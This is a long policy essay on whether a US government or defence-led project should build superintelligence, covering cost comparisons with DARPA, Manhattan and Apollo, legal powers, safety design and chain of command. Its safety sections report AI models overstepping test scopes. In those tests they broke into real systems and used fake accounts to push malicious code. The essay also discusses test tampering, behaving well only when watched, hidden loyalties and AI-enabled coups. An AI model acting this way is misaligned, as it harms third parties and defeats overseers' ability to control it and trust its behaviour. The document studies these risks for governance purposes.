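American companies would also find it hard to use this time, because their closest competitors are usually each other. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were level at the top of Epoch AI's index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. A company that paused for three months to test its model would probably fall behind another American company before it fell behind a Chinese one. This is a good argument for government involvement, since the state could pass a law making them all pause together, without owning the companies or directing their research.

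A lead might also help in negotiations. Aschenbrenner suggested that once the United States was clearly ahead, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the Chinese programme. China might accept if it thought it was certain to lose. But China would have to trust the United States to keep its promises after gaining an overwhelming advantage. American talk of dominance, such as Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues), makes that harder. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that they would get better terms by negotiating while still only a few months behind.

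## Which agency could build it, and at what cost?

If the US government decided to build superintelligence despite China's likely response, it would need money and an agency to lead the work. DARPA has the longest history with AI, but its budget is tiny compared with what companies now spend on data centres. Supporters of a larger effort usually compare it to the Manhattan Project or NASA's Apollo Moon programme.

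### DARPA, the Manhattan Project and Apollo

| | DARPA | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Hundreds of separate advances | An atomic bomb, before Germany could build one | A crewed Moon landing before 1970 |
| Science at the start | Often unproven | Basic physics known, much of the engineering unknown | Physics well understood, engineering very hard |
| Secrecy | Varies by programme | Very strict | Mostly public |
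| People | About 250 government staff, who fund outside teams | More than 100,000 | About 400,000 at the peak |
| Money | $4.3 billion in 2026 | About $2 billion in total, at 1940s prices | About $25 billion in total, at 1960s prices |

DARPA spreads its money across many small programmes because nobody knows in advance which ideas will work. It can afford to let most of them miss their targets because each is small. This approach suits a field in which researchers still disagree about the basic method. It would not have produced a Moon rocket, which needed thousands of people working to one design.

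Physicists had worked out the main theory of the atomic bomb before the Army took over the project in 1942. Roughly nine-tenths of the money then went on plants to make uranium and plutonium, not on designing the weapon. The engineering was still uncertain, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several methods of enriching uranium at once. In 1944 the scientists at Los Alamos found that their design for a plutonium bomb would not work and had to switch to a different one. Like DARPA, Groves funded several approaches at once, but all of his were meant to produce an atomic bomb.

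Apollo had an equally definite goal, which President John F. Kennedy announced with a deadline in 1961. Because NASA did the work in public, Congress could hold open hearings after a fire killed three astronauts during a 1967 test.

A superintelligence programme would probably cost as much as either project, and its science would be less settled than theirs. It also could not match the Manhattan Project's secrecy. Everyone Harris and Harris asked, from intelligence officials to energy specialists, agreed that such a programme would use too much electricity to hide. The intelligence specialists thought that splitting the computers among several states would not solve this, because the links between the sites would be too vulnerable.

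### Criticism of the nuclear comparison

Officials freely compare AI with the atomic bomb. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

Gibbons accepts that the analogy highlights one real danger, that single individuals make enormously consequential decisions. A US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier company can decide to release a powerful model. But a nuclear launch kills people directly, whereas a released model does harm later, when somebody uses it to plan a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. She wants the government to have more time to deal with such threats, and a crash programme would not give it that time.

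Her point also affects how an agency would have to organise the work. Groves had done his job once the Army had a few working bombs, but an AI agency would have to decide every few months who could use the latest model, and for what.

An article in Lawfare makes the related criticism that AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology than a "wonder weapon". This is convincing for AGI, which would be useful in almost every office and factory, but less so for a superintelligence that could disable a rival's networks, because a general-purpose system can also be a weapon.

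The economic historian Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, thinks the main difference between AI development and the Manhattan Project is financial. Private investors are paying for AI, and he cites a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. Companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value on 30 October, partly because investors were worried about AI spending. A government that took over the work would therefore find it expensive to stop, even if its scientists advised it to.

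### Is AI ready for one large push?

More money speeds up research only if people know roughly what to spend it on. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) propose a way to judge when AI research has reached that point. They argue that even if the United States had spent 40% of its national output on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably would not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet divided the problem into parts that separate teams could work on, such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosives.

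They use "runway" to mean the stage at which a huge engineering effort could succeed within a few years. They think DARPA wrongly believed it had reached this stage when it started Strategic Computing.

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that a field is ready:

- Researchers have a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They can predict how much progress a given amount of computing power, data or other resources will bring.
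- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- There are several approaches to try at once.
- Experiments give quick results.
- Well-informed companies and governments act as if the goal is within reach.

In 2020 they thought AI was probably not ready. Almost none of the leading laboratories said they had a full engineering plan for AGI, and none had secured even a few billion dollars a year.

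The evidence on spending now suggests the opposite. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four companies spent more than $210 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the total that five companies have promised for data centres, leases and energy. Companies probably wouldn't commit so much without some idea of how to use it, but they could build data centres without any plan for superintelligence, because data centres also earn money by answering customers' questions.

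AI also clearly meets two of the other conditions. Progress depends heavily on equipment, and rival companies are trying different methods at the same time.

Feedback is quick in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and much slower for a research project that takes a year. It is slowest for control, because nobody can test a control method on a superintelligence before one exists. Researchers can forecast fairly well how extra compute will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but not when the model will learn to choose good research projects.

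The list of smaller problems is the weakest part. The companies have a working plan for AGI, which is to train larger models, give them more practice on tasks with checkable answers and let them do more of the research. The plan for superintelligence relies on AI systems to work out many of the later steps.

AI in 2026 therefore meets most of the test for AGI. The case is much weaker for a superintelligence that people can control, because research on control still has no agreed plan or quick way to check results. A large push now would probably improve models' capabilities faster than people's ability to control them.

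Levin and Maas also considered that AI might never have a runway, because AGI might depend on one last discovery that cost almost nothing to apply. They thought this unlikely, since large engineering efforts had completed every comparable project they looked at. If it were true, a giant project would waste most of its money, and DARPA's many small bets would be the better approach.

### The sums

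The Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4% of US national output in their most expensive years, according to figures that Levin and Maas cite. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts a defence bill of $1,072.7 billion at 3.22% of output. This implies an economy of about $33.3 trillion, so the same 0.4% share would now be about $133 billion a year.

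Company spending is much larger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plan up to $828 billion of capital investment in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses and SpaceX builds rockets. *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (IEEE ComSoc, 2025) put the AI share at roughly 75% for a similar group, with Oracle in place of SpaceX.

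| Spending | Amount per year | Compared with US output |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA, fiscal 2026 | $4.3 billion | 0.013% |
| Manhattan Project or Apollo at its peak, scaled to today's economy | $133 billion | 0.4% |
| AI investment by the five companies, if it is 75% of the total | up to $621 billion | 1.9% |
| All capital investment by the five companies, 2026 | up to $828 billion | 2.5% |

The five companies will spend as much as DARPA's annual budget in less than two days. Their AI spending alone would match it in about two and a half days.

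These figures exaggerate the difference in some ways, because some of the data centres are outside the United States and many of the machines will serve customers instead of training new models. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing for research and training alone, which is more than DARPA's entire budget for 2026.

The Pentagon could find $133 billion if Congress agreed. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows that the president asked to raise all Pentagon research and development funding from $210.4 billion to $343.7 billion for fiscal 2027, an increase that is coincidentally also about $133 billion. But most of the Pentagon's research money is for aircraft, missiles and other weapons, and the armed services would fight to keep it.

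The same budget contains a smaller but more relevant request. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* describes a new item, Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, that would cost almost as much as DARPA. All the money would come through reconciliation, a special procedure separate from the regular annual budget. That makes the funding a poor foundation for a long programme, since the Pentagon would have to find another source once it ran out.

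Even $133 billion would be slightly less than the $145 billion that Meta alone may invest this year. Levin and Maas imagined a state project with at least ten times the resources of existing projects, a scale that private companies could not afford. Ten times Alphabet's planned investment would be about $2 trillion a year, nearly twice the whole defence bill.

Data centre capacity is a limit, as well as money. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned investment for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering this capacity. A new government project would have to compete for the same capacity or take it from someone else.

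### Who would own it, and who would pay?

After speaking to officials from dozens of departments and agencies, Harris and Harris concluded that if one department oversaw a national project, it would probably have to be the Energy Department. DARPA would play a supporting role, along with the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command. They thought the Energy Department could sustain larger projects than DARPA, and it already has experience with supercomputers, energy, security and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

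*Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (Poneman, 2024) makes much the same case. Poneman points out that the department and its predecessors have protected nuclear secrets since the 1940s, and that its laboratories have three of the world's fastest supercomputers. He also says it could support several companies at once while protecting each one's intellectual property. He used to be the department's deputy secretary, so he knows it well but is hardly neutral.

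The department's supercomputers are a weaker qualification than they seem. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has about 44,000 of the processors that do most of its computing, fewer than half as many as xAI's Colossus had when it opened. Harris and Harris acknowledge that the department has limited experience with the kind of machine used to train modern AI.

Most of the energy, defence and security specialists interviewed, including some inside government, did not think the government could run the project well from day to day. Frontier research changes too quickly, and companies can hire people and commit money much faster than a government department can. Companies also have more experience, having built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023 compared with two built by governments, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

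Harris and Harris therefore want a partnership in which the companies do the technical work. Officials would supervise it at a high level and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command. With a civilian department in charge, this national project would not really be defence-led.

They doubt that the government could pay for everything. When they wrote in April 2025, the large cloud companies expected to invest about $300 billion that year, equal to almost a fifth of the federal spending that Congress sets each year. The five companies' plans for 2026 are well over twice as large.

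The best solution they heard was to give private investors a share of the returns. If the project developed a model that it could safely sell, the profits would go to those investors. If several companies merged into the project, it could divide the revenue according to what each had been worth. The government would pay for security, control research and oversight, which investors have little reason to fund. Congress would have to provide money that did not expire at the end of the year, which it rarely likes to do because this reduces its power over the budget.

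This arrangement would keep private money in the project but create a conflict of interest. Investors would earn nothing from a model that was too dangerous to sell, so they would press officials to declare it safe. The pressure would be greatest for the most capable models, which would have cost the most to build. Harris and Harris themselves warn that dividing revenue by company value risks regulatory capture, where an industry gains control over the officials meant to supervise it.

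### What could the government force companies to do?

Existing law gives the government strong powers over supplies and some kinds of information, but no clear power to make an unwilling company build a superintelligence.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most useful of these laws. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of a supplier's other business, and Title III allows loans and other support to expand production. The think tank IFP recommended in 2025 that the government use Title I to speed up deliveries of gas turbines and transformers for AI data centres, and use Title III loans to support projects in return for better security. This would offer companies something they want, so it should meet little resistance.

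Ordering a company to supply an AI model would be harder. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier can reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has never sold. A frontier company could argue that this covers its unreleased models. It would have a weaker case for refusing to sell the government a model it already sold to other customers, though the two sides could still dispute the terms of use. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

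The Act originally let the president requisition property as well, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He did not rely on any law that authorised the seizure, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. A president who seized a frontier company's data centres without Congress's approval would probably face the same objection.

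Secrecy orders have a narrower use. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defence agency thinks publication would harm national security. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. But the process starts with a patent application, so frontier companies can avoid it by keeping their most valuable methods as trade secrets. An order also cannot make the inventor continue the research.

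The government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. It could therefore classify work done under a Pentagon contract, but not a discovery that a company made entirely with its own money. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act covers information about their design whoever produces it. In 1979 the government used that law to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after others published similar information. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would face constitutional challenges over free speech. It would also be hard to enforce, because thousands of people already know most of the relevant science.

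If Congress authorised a takeover, the government would have to pay the owners what the company was worth. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, more than 115 times DARPA's annual budget. Taking only the model weights might cost less, but the Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, so the company could still claim compensation. The government usually owes no compensation for rules that leave a company in possession of its business, so a law setting security standards for every frontier company would be far cheaper than buying one of them.

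### What a DARPA-sized programme could and could not do

DARPA's money would achieve the most on problems that don't require a frontier training run. IFP suggests a large research effort on interpretability, with separate prizes for different parts of the problem. It also proposes a contest to design enclosures that protect AI chips from tampering without slowing them down. Judges could test the enclosures by hiring people to break into them. DARPA already offers prizes of up to $10 million.

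IFP also proposes using AI to prove mathematically that software has no bugs. Engineers needed five years to do this for seL4, the small core of an operating system. If AI greatly reduced the work these proofs take, DARPA could help protect both military networks and the computers that store model weights. This work would be valuable regardless of who built superintelligence, or whether anyone did.

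An average DARPA programme, at $15 million, is too small to fund a frontier model. At $2 an hour for an advanced chip, a common rental price in 2025, it could rent about 850 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. DARPA's whole budget could rent about 250,000, enough to train a large model, but the agency would have to cancel everything else it does and find the same money again for the next model.

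DARPA could borrow companies' models for its research, as the teams in the AI Cyber Challenge did, but the companies would still decide how to build the next ones. DARPA could also discover a cheap new method that made further scaling unnecessary, but it would probably have to hand the method to a frontier company to test it at full scale.

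## Would state control make the system safer?

A state programme could be safer or much more dangerous than those of today's companies, because state control would change who could stop the work, who could inspect it and how much pressure its leaders felt to hurry. It would not solve the main safety problem, which is that nobody in government or industry yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control.

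### A problem for any builder

Engineers train an AI model by rewarding good results rather than writing its goals into it, so the model may learn something different from what they meant. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a test may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the test. If both get the same score, engineers can't tell from the score which one the model has learned. A capable model may also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. A defence agency would face the same problems, because it would use the same training methods as AI companies and probably hire some of their engineers.

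Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July, including one it had not released. Anthropic rated as "low" the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its previous rating was "very low", according to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to be able to work against their overseers undetected. It lists several ways this could be wrong, including that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow.

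METR reviewed this part of the document in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

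The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the document, but its main finding was that the models were safe chiefly because of their limits. This is a problem for any superintelligence programme, whether run by a company or a ministry, because its purpose would be to remove those limits.

### The test incidents of 2026

In September Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models ran without the cyber safeguards used on released products, as is normal in such tests.

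Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had earlier sent Congress a letter saying the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", which it later walked back. Both explanations are partly true. A correct configuration would have prevented the break-ins, but a careful human tester who saw signs that the target was a real company would have stopped to ask.

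Anthropic was also slow to find all the cases. It first searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents. It found the fourth, from January, after coming across records that the first search had missed. A wider search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had similar trouble in July when it tested seven models on simulated networks and deliberately left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs, as the company confirms in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer unconnected with the test to accept malicious code. The developer did not accept it, and AISI found no real harm. An OpenAI model also exceeded the scope, though less often.

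Newer models behaved much better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, but AISI can't rule out that the models had detected that they were being tested. A state programme would have to settle questions like this before trusting its own system, and AISI's experience suggests that being part of a government doesn't make them easier to answer.

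### The case that a state programme would be safer

A frontier company that stops to investigate a worrying result loses ground to companies that carry on. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. Commercial pressure shows even in companies that would like to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's doubled pace with its chief executive's public calls for restraint. A single government project could set one limit for everybody, and no American competitor would gain from its caution.

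This advantage depends on having only one project. SCSP's proposal for several Manhattan-style programmes would recreate some of the rivalry inside the government, because their directors would compete for money and computers.

Better security would help prevent loss of control as well as spying. The barriers that stop a spy from copying the model weights out of a data centre also make it harder for a model to get out. An isolated network would have prevented all four of the break-ins Anthropic described in September. But isolation would become harder to maintain as the system became more useful. A superintelligence cut off from the outside world could plan the defence of a power grid but not carry it out, so commanders would be tempted to connect it.

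A government can also order its own programme to stop, and sometimes does so in the middle of a race. After the fatal Apollo fire of 1967, NASA flew no crews for about 20 months, despite its deadline and its competition with the Soviet Union. But in January 1986 it launched the space shuttle Challenger after a contractor's engineers had advised against flying in such cold weather, and seven astronauts died. A superintelligence programme might have to stop on the strength of a warning alone, because after an accident it could be too late.

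A state programme could spend public money on control research and give the researchers full access to its most advanced models. University teams usually have to work with whatever models companies offer them. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each approach to control its own team, because nobody knows which will work. Such a programme would have an advantage over DARPA's small research grants, provided that its leaders wait for the results.

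### The case that it would be more dangerous

A secret programme would lose much of the outside criticism that companies now receive. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk assessment, it agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate. It noticed, for instance, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". Outside scrutiny also helped indirectly in August, when assembling material to share with METR led Anthropic to discover the records it had missed.

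Access has improved since then. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Six METR evaluators get employee-level access at Anthropic") that six METR staff can use the company's internal systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines how AI agents might escape control inside four companies. METR's president also testified publicly about such agents to a Senate subcommittee in September (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

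A defence programme could give cleared inspectors even fuller access and compel cooperation that companies now offer voluntarily. Companies keep secrets too. Anthropic kept secret much of the evidence behind METR's November assessment of the company's pace, but METR could still publish its conclusions and state that important evidence was missing. Inspectors of a classified programme might not be able to tell the public even that they had concerns.

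Pressure to deploy against a rival could be worse than commercial pressure, because officials may believe that the country's survival is at stake. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, greater hostility between the teams makes the leading team less careful. In a real race, the leading team may also misjudge how close its rivals are. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had taken risks because of mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. The project had begun largely out of fear of a German bomb, yet it continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Army tested its first bomb that July. It continued partly because of the war with Japan, and probably also because a project of that size had become hard to stop.

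Military goals could also make the system less safe. The models that misbehaved in 2026 were doing cyberattack exercises with their usual safeguards switched off. Testers do this for a few days, but a defence agency that wanted a weapon might do it permanently. Its system would then have to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones in confusing situations, which Mythos 5 failed to do. The armed forces do have a strong interest in fixing this, because a weapon that chooses its own targets is useless to a commander.

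If a single project's method of control had a hidden flaw, there would be no rival laboratory using a different method to notice it. But having many builders is also dangerous, because one uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough for a disaster. If five companies each had an independent 5% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 23%, and a single project would be safer as long as its own risk was lower than that. Because the companies use similar methods, their mistakes would not be independent, which lowers the 23% figure. The comparison therefore depends on whether a single project would be about as careful as a typical company or much less careful.

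### A design for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a government could make a centralised AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the United States should pursue one. She promises four priorities in her abstract but sets out only three in the paper. She says the project should keep assessing how hard it is to control systems more intelligent than people, and should remain able to give up rapid development if the evidence is unfavourable. It should also plan from the beginning for what happens after it succeeds, including how to use its advantage without violence or provoking an attack.

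She then proposes seven safety features, drawing partly on interviews with specialists.

| Feature | What it is for | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels | Getting engineers' warnings to leaders quickly | Better tests for dangerous abilities |
| Pause rules | Halting work before a risk becomes extreme | Tests for extreme dangers, and a way to show that advanced models are safe |
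| Civilian board | Approving or refusing large training runs and risky uses | An act of Congress and qualified members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | Checking safety work and estimating the chance of catastrophe | A reliable method of making such estimates |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Tracking rivals and preparing for threats, thefts or a pause | Mostly existing skills |
| Verification project | Letting states check that others obey limits on AI | New chip technology and inspection methods |
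| Plan for automated research | Limiting how much AI research AI systems may do themselves | Ways to supervise systems that work faster than people |

The reporting channels could start soon. Engineers would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased effective compute by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes copying an American system for urgent intelligence, which cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. Staff could also challenge a decision anonymously through a representative.

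Her pause rules would let even a junior engineer halt a training run immediately, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. The engineer might have to justify the pause within an hour, and more senior people would have to approve a longer one. One designated person would carry out the order and would have no contact with the model, so that it could not dissuade them. The president could also order a halt.

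To resume, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low. They would need one before training began, after the first stage of training, before using the model inside the project, and before giving it any new access. At each point a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Nuclear regulators similarly require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can estimate that from known faults in pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's is not yet possible.

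The verification project has a better chance of finishing in time. One proposal is for chips that would refuse to run forbidden work. Convincing prototypes might be possible after about 18 months of concerted effort, but putting the chips into use could take years. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways of monitoring nuclear explosions in 1988, while they were still rivals.

The plan for automated research is already relevant. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a fixed limit on how much AI can speed up development, because she argues that making it 30 times as fast might require 30 times as many hours of human review. METR estimates that Anthropic is working at 1.9 times its earlier pace, which by the same reasoning would require nearly twice as many review hours. More staff could handle that increase, but probably not a 30-fold one unless AI systems did most of the reviewing. Someone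 would then have to check those systems.

A project that honestly followed this design would have to stop before building a superintelligence unless researchers first made several breakthroughs. Hastings-Woodhouse largely agrees and thinks the project should prepare for having to stop.

### The objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues against a US national project altogether. In the project it describes, the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since 2000 and wants an international halt.

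Such a project would have to keep its lead over other countries, overcome any technical limits, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war and keep control of its systems. It would then have to turn its lead into a decisive advantage without anyone using the system to seize power at home. Barnett and Scher think some of these tasks are so difficult that attempting the project would be unacceptably dangerous. Failure at almost any of them would ruin the plan, and the most serious failures, war and loss of control, could not be undone.

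They compare the project with three alternatives. "Lock-in" means a lasting bad outcome such as a worldwide authoritarian regime.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deterring each other by sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
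| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements, and the ranking reflects what Barnett and Scher already believed about control. They consider loss of control the default result of building superintelligence soon, so they rate the risk as high whether a company or a government does it. Someone who thought control was merely difficult might give a careful state project a better rating than a group of competing companies. Even on Barnett and Scher's assumptions, a national project reduces misuse compared with leaving the work to companies, because fewer people have access, but it increases the risks of war and lock-in.

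Hastings-Woodhouse's design would answer part of this objection. Her pause rules and safety cases address loss of control, her crisis plans and verification project would make war somewhat less likely, and the board and auditors would give some protection against a seizure of power. But nothing in the design would keep the United States ahead, and every pause would shorten its lead. A government that wanted a decisive advantage would therefore repeatedly find reasons to overrule the board, and those reasons would seem strongest when a rival was close.

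The two papers are closer than they first appear, because Barnett and Scher criticise a project committed to winning, while Hastings-Woodhouse describes one willing to give up. If her project found that it couldn't control its next model, it would stop, tell China and seek a treaty, which is close to what Barnett and Scher want. Their research agenda includes the question of how a national project could recognise that its own strategy was too dangerous. Her design is a reasonable attempt at an answer, but only if the people in charge would act on what they learned.

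### Has anyone used a stopping rule?

The best evidence on this question would be a programme that had obeyed a stopping rule. The programme would have to publish the limit in advance, reach it, and then halt even though halting was a real setback, and outsiders would have to be able to confirm that it had halted. No government has done this with an AI system it was building.

The companies' record is mixed. Nathan Calvin, a critic, complained that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed costly steps the company had taken for safety, including delaying Mythos. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*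 (2026) adds that the July models may plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous assessment. The revision may have been an improvement, but if a company can rewrite its own limits, they give little reason to expect it to stop.

Governments have stopped other people's work more readily than their own. In June the US government quickly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest system, whereas Congress's ban on Total Information Awareness did not fully stop that programme. AISI did change its own practice after an accident, and no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests. But it gave up little by doing so, because it is not competing with other developers.

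A defence agency could provide better evidence that it would keep to its own limits before it built anything. It could publish limits for the commercial models it already uses, let an outside body test them, and agree to withdraw any model that crossed a limit. If it then went without a tool its officers valued while a rival kept using something similar, the case for trusting it with a larger programme would be much stronger. If it raised the limit instead, there would be little reason to trust its rules for pausing work on a superintelligence.

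## Who would command it, and who could refuse?

A superintelligence that reliably obeyed its controllers would remove a check on their power, because they would no longer need soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse orders.

### Why obedience is dangerous

Even dictators need other people's cooperation. A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need officials to falsify the result, police to arrest the winner and soldiers to face the crowds. Some would refuse and others would warn journalists, so a president who expects this may never try. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI that could do all these jobs would remove this obstacle.

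A leader could make the AI loyal openly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis with a rival country. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. The robots may then carry out illegal orders, including ones that help the head of state seize power.

The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI project who had replaced most of its engineers with AI could tell those systems to make the next generation loyal to that person, without anyone else knowing. That generation would do the same to its successors, until one of them controlled weapons. Researchers have built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, though this is much simpler than passing a loyalty through several generations.

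A third possibility is that a few people keep the most capable system for themselves and use it to plan a coup or hack the army's robots. They might not need to control the whole army. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

All this depends on AI far beyond today's. The robot scenarios also need machines that can replace soldiers, which may arrive well after software that can replace analysts. Forethought accepts that governments will face pressure to make military AI obey the law. But a defence-led programme would put the most capable system and the weapons under the same command, and secrecy would limit how many people could check the system for hidden loyalties.

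### One project or several?

Merging American efforts into one project would make superintelligence easier to guard, since fewer buildings and staff would need protection. Congress would have only one organisation to inspect, and fewer people would have access to a system that could help a terrorist.

Supporters of a merger can add that companies concentrate power too. One researcher told Harris and Harris that the chief executive of a leading laboratory was "power-hungry". They asked others who had dealt with the executive, and most broadly agreed. A former OpenAI researcher said the function of the company's board was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed. These opinions are anonymous, but the problem is real. If AI does most of the research, a few people could run a company's most advanced work without many colleagues knowing what it involved.

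Having several projects gives better protection against a coup. If only one organisation had superintelligence, no outsider would have a system good enough to find a hidden loyalty in that superintelligence or resist an attack by it. Forethought thinks a single project would significantly increase the danger, and advises governments to avoid centralisation unless they need it to reduce other risks. In their 2024 Forethought essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson also tentatively opposed merging projects, largely because of the power it would give to whoever ran the combined one.

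However, once AI can do AI research better than people, the leading project might pull so far ahead that the others no longer provide a check on it. Forethought therefore wants developers to share their most advanced capabilities with several independent groups.

It also wants armed forces to buy AI from more than one supplier, and it wants no single person to be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The history of coups suggests this would be hard to achieve. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, someone who secretly controlled one company's robots would still have far more than a few battalions. The other two-thirds would help stop the coup only if someone was able and willing to order them to intervene.

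### The chain of command

Whether there were one project or several, someone would have to decide who could give the system orders. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They want checks in place well before anyone needs them, because a small group that already controlled the system could corrupt the project.

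Some of the proposed safeguards came from specialists in nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. The project would look for signs that any of them was under duress or foreign influence, and check that their communications were secure. If the AI was very good at persuasion, nobody would be allowed to use it alone.

The overseers would also talk directly and constantly to the project's researchers, who would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. Dozens of people in companies and government complained to Harris and Harris that company policy teams filter what officials hear. This may be the easiest proposal to carry out, since a government could require the same access to researchers at today's companies.

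Harris and Harris leave much of the design open, including how many people must approve a decision and which decisions count as major. They also acknowledge that security conflicts with accountability. To prevent leaks, the project would have to tell as few people as possible about its most important decisions, but those decisions need the most scrutiny.

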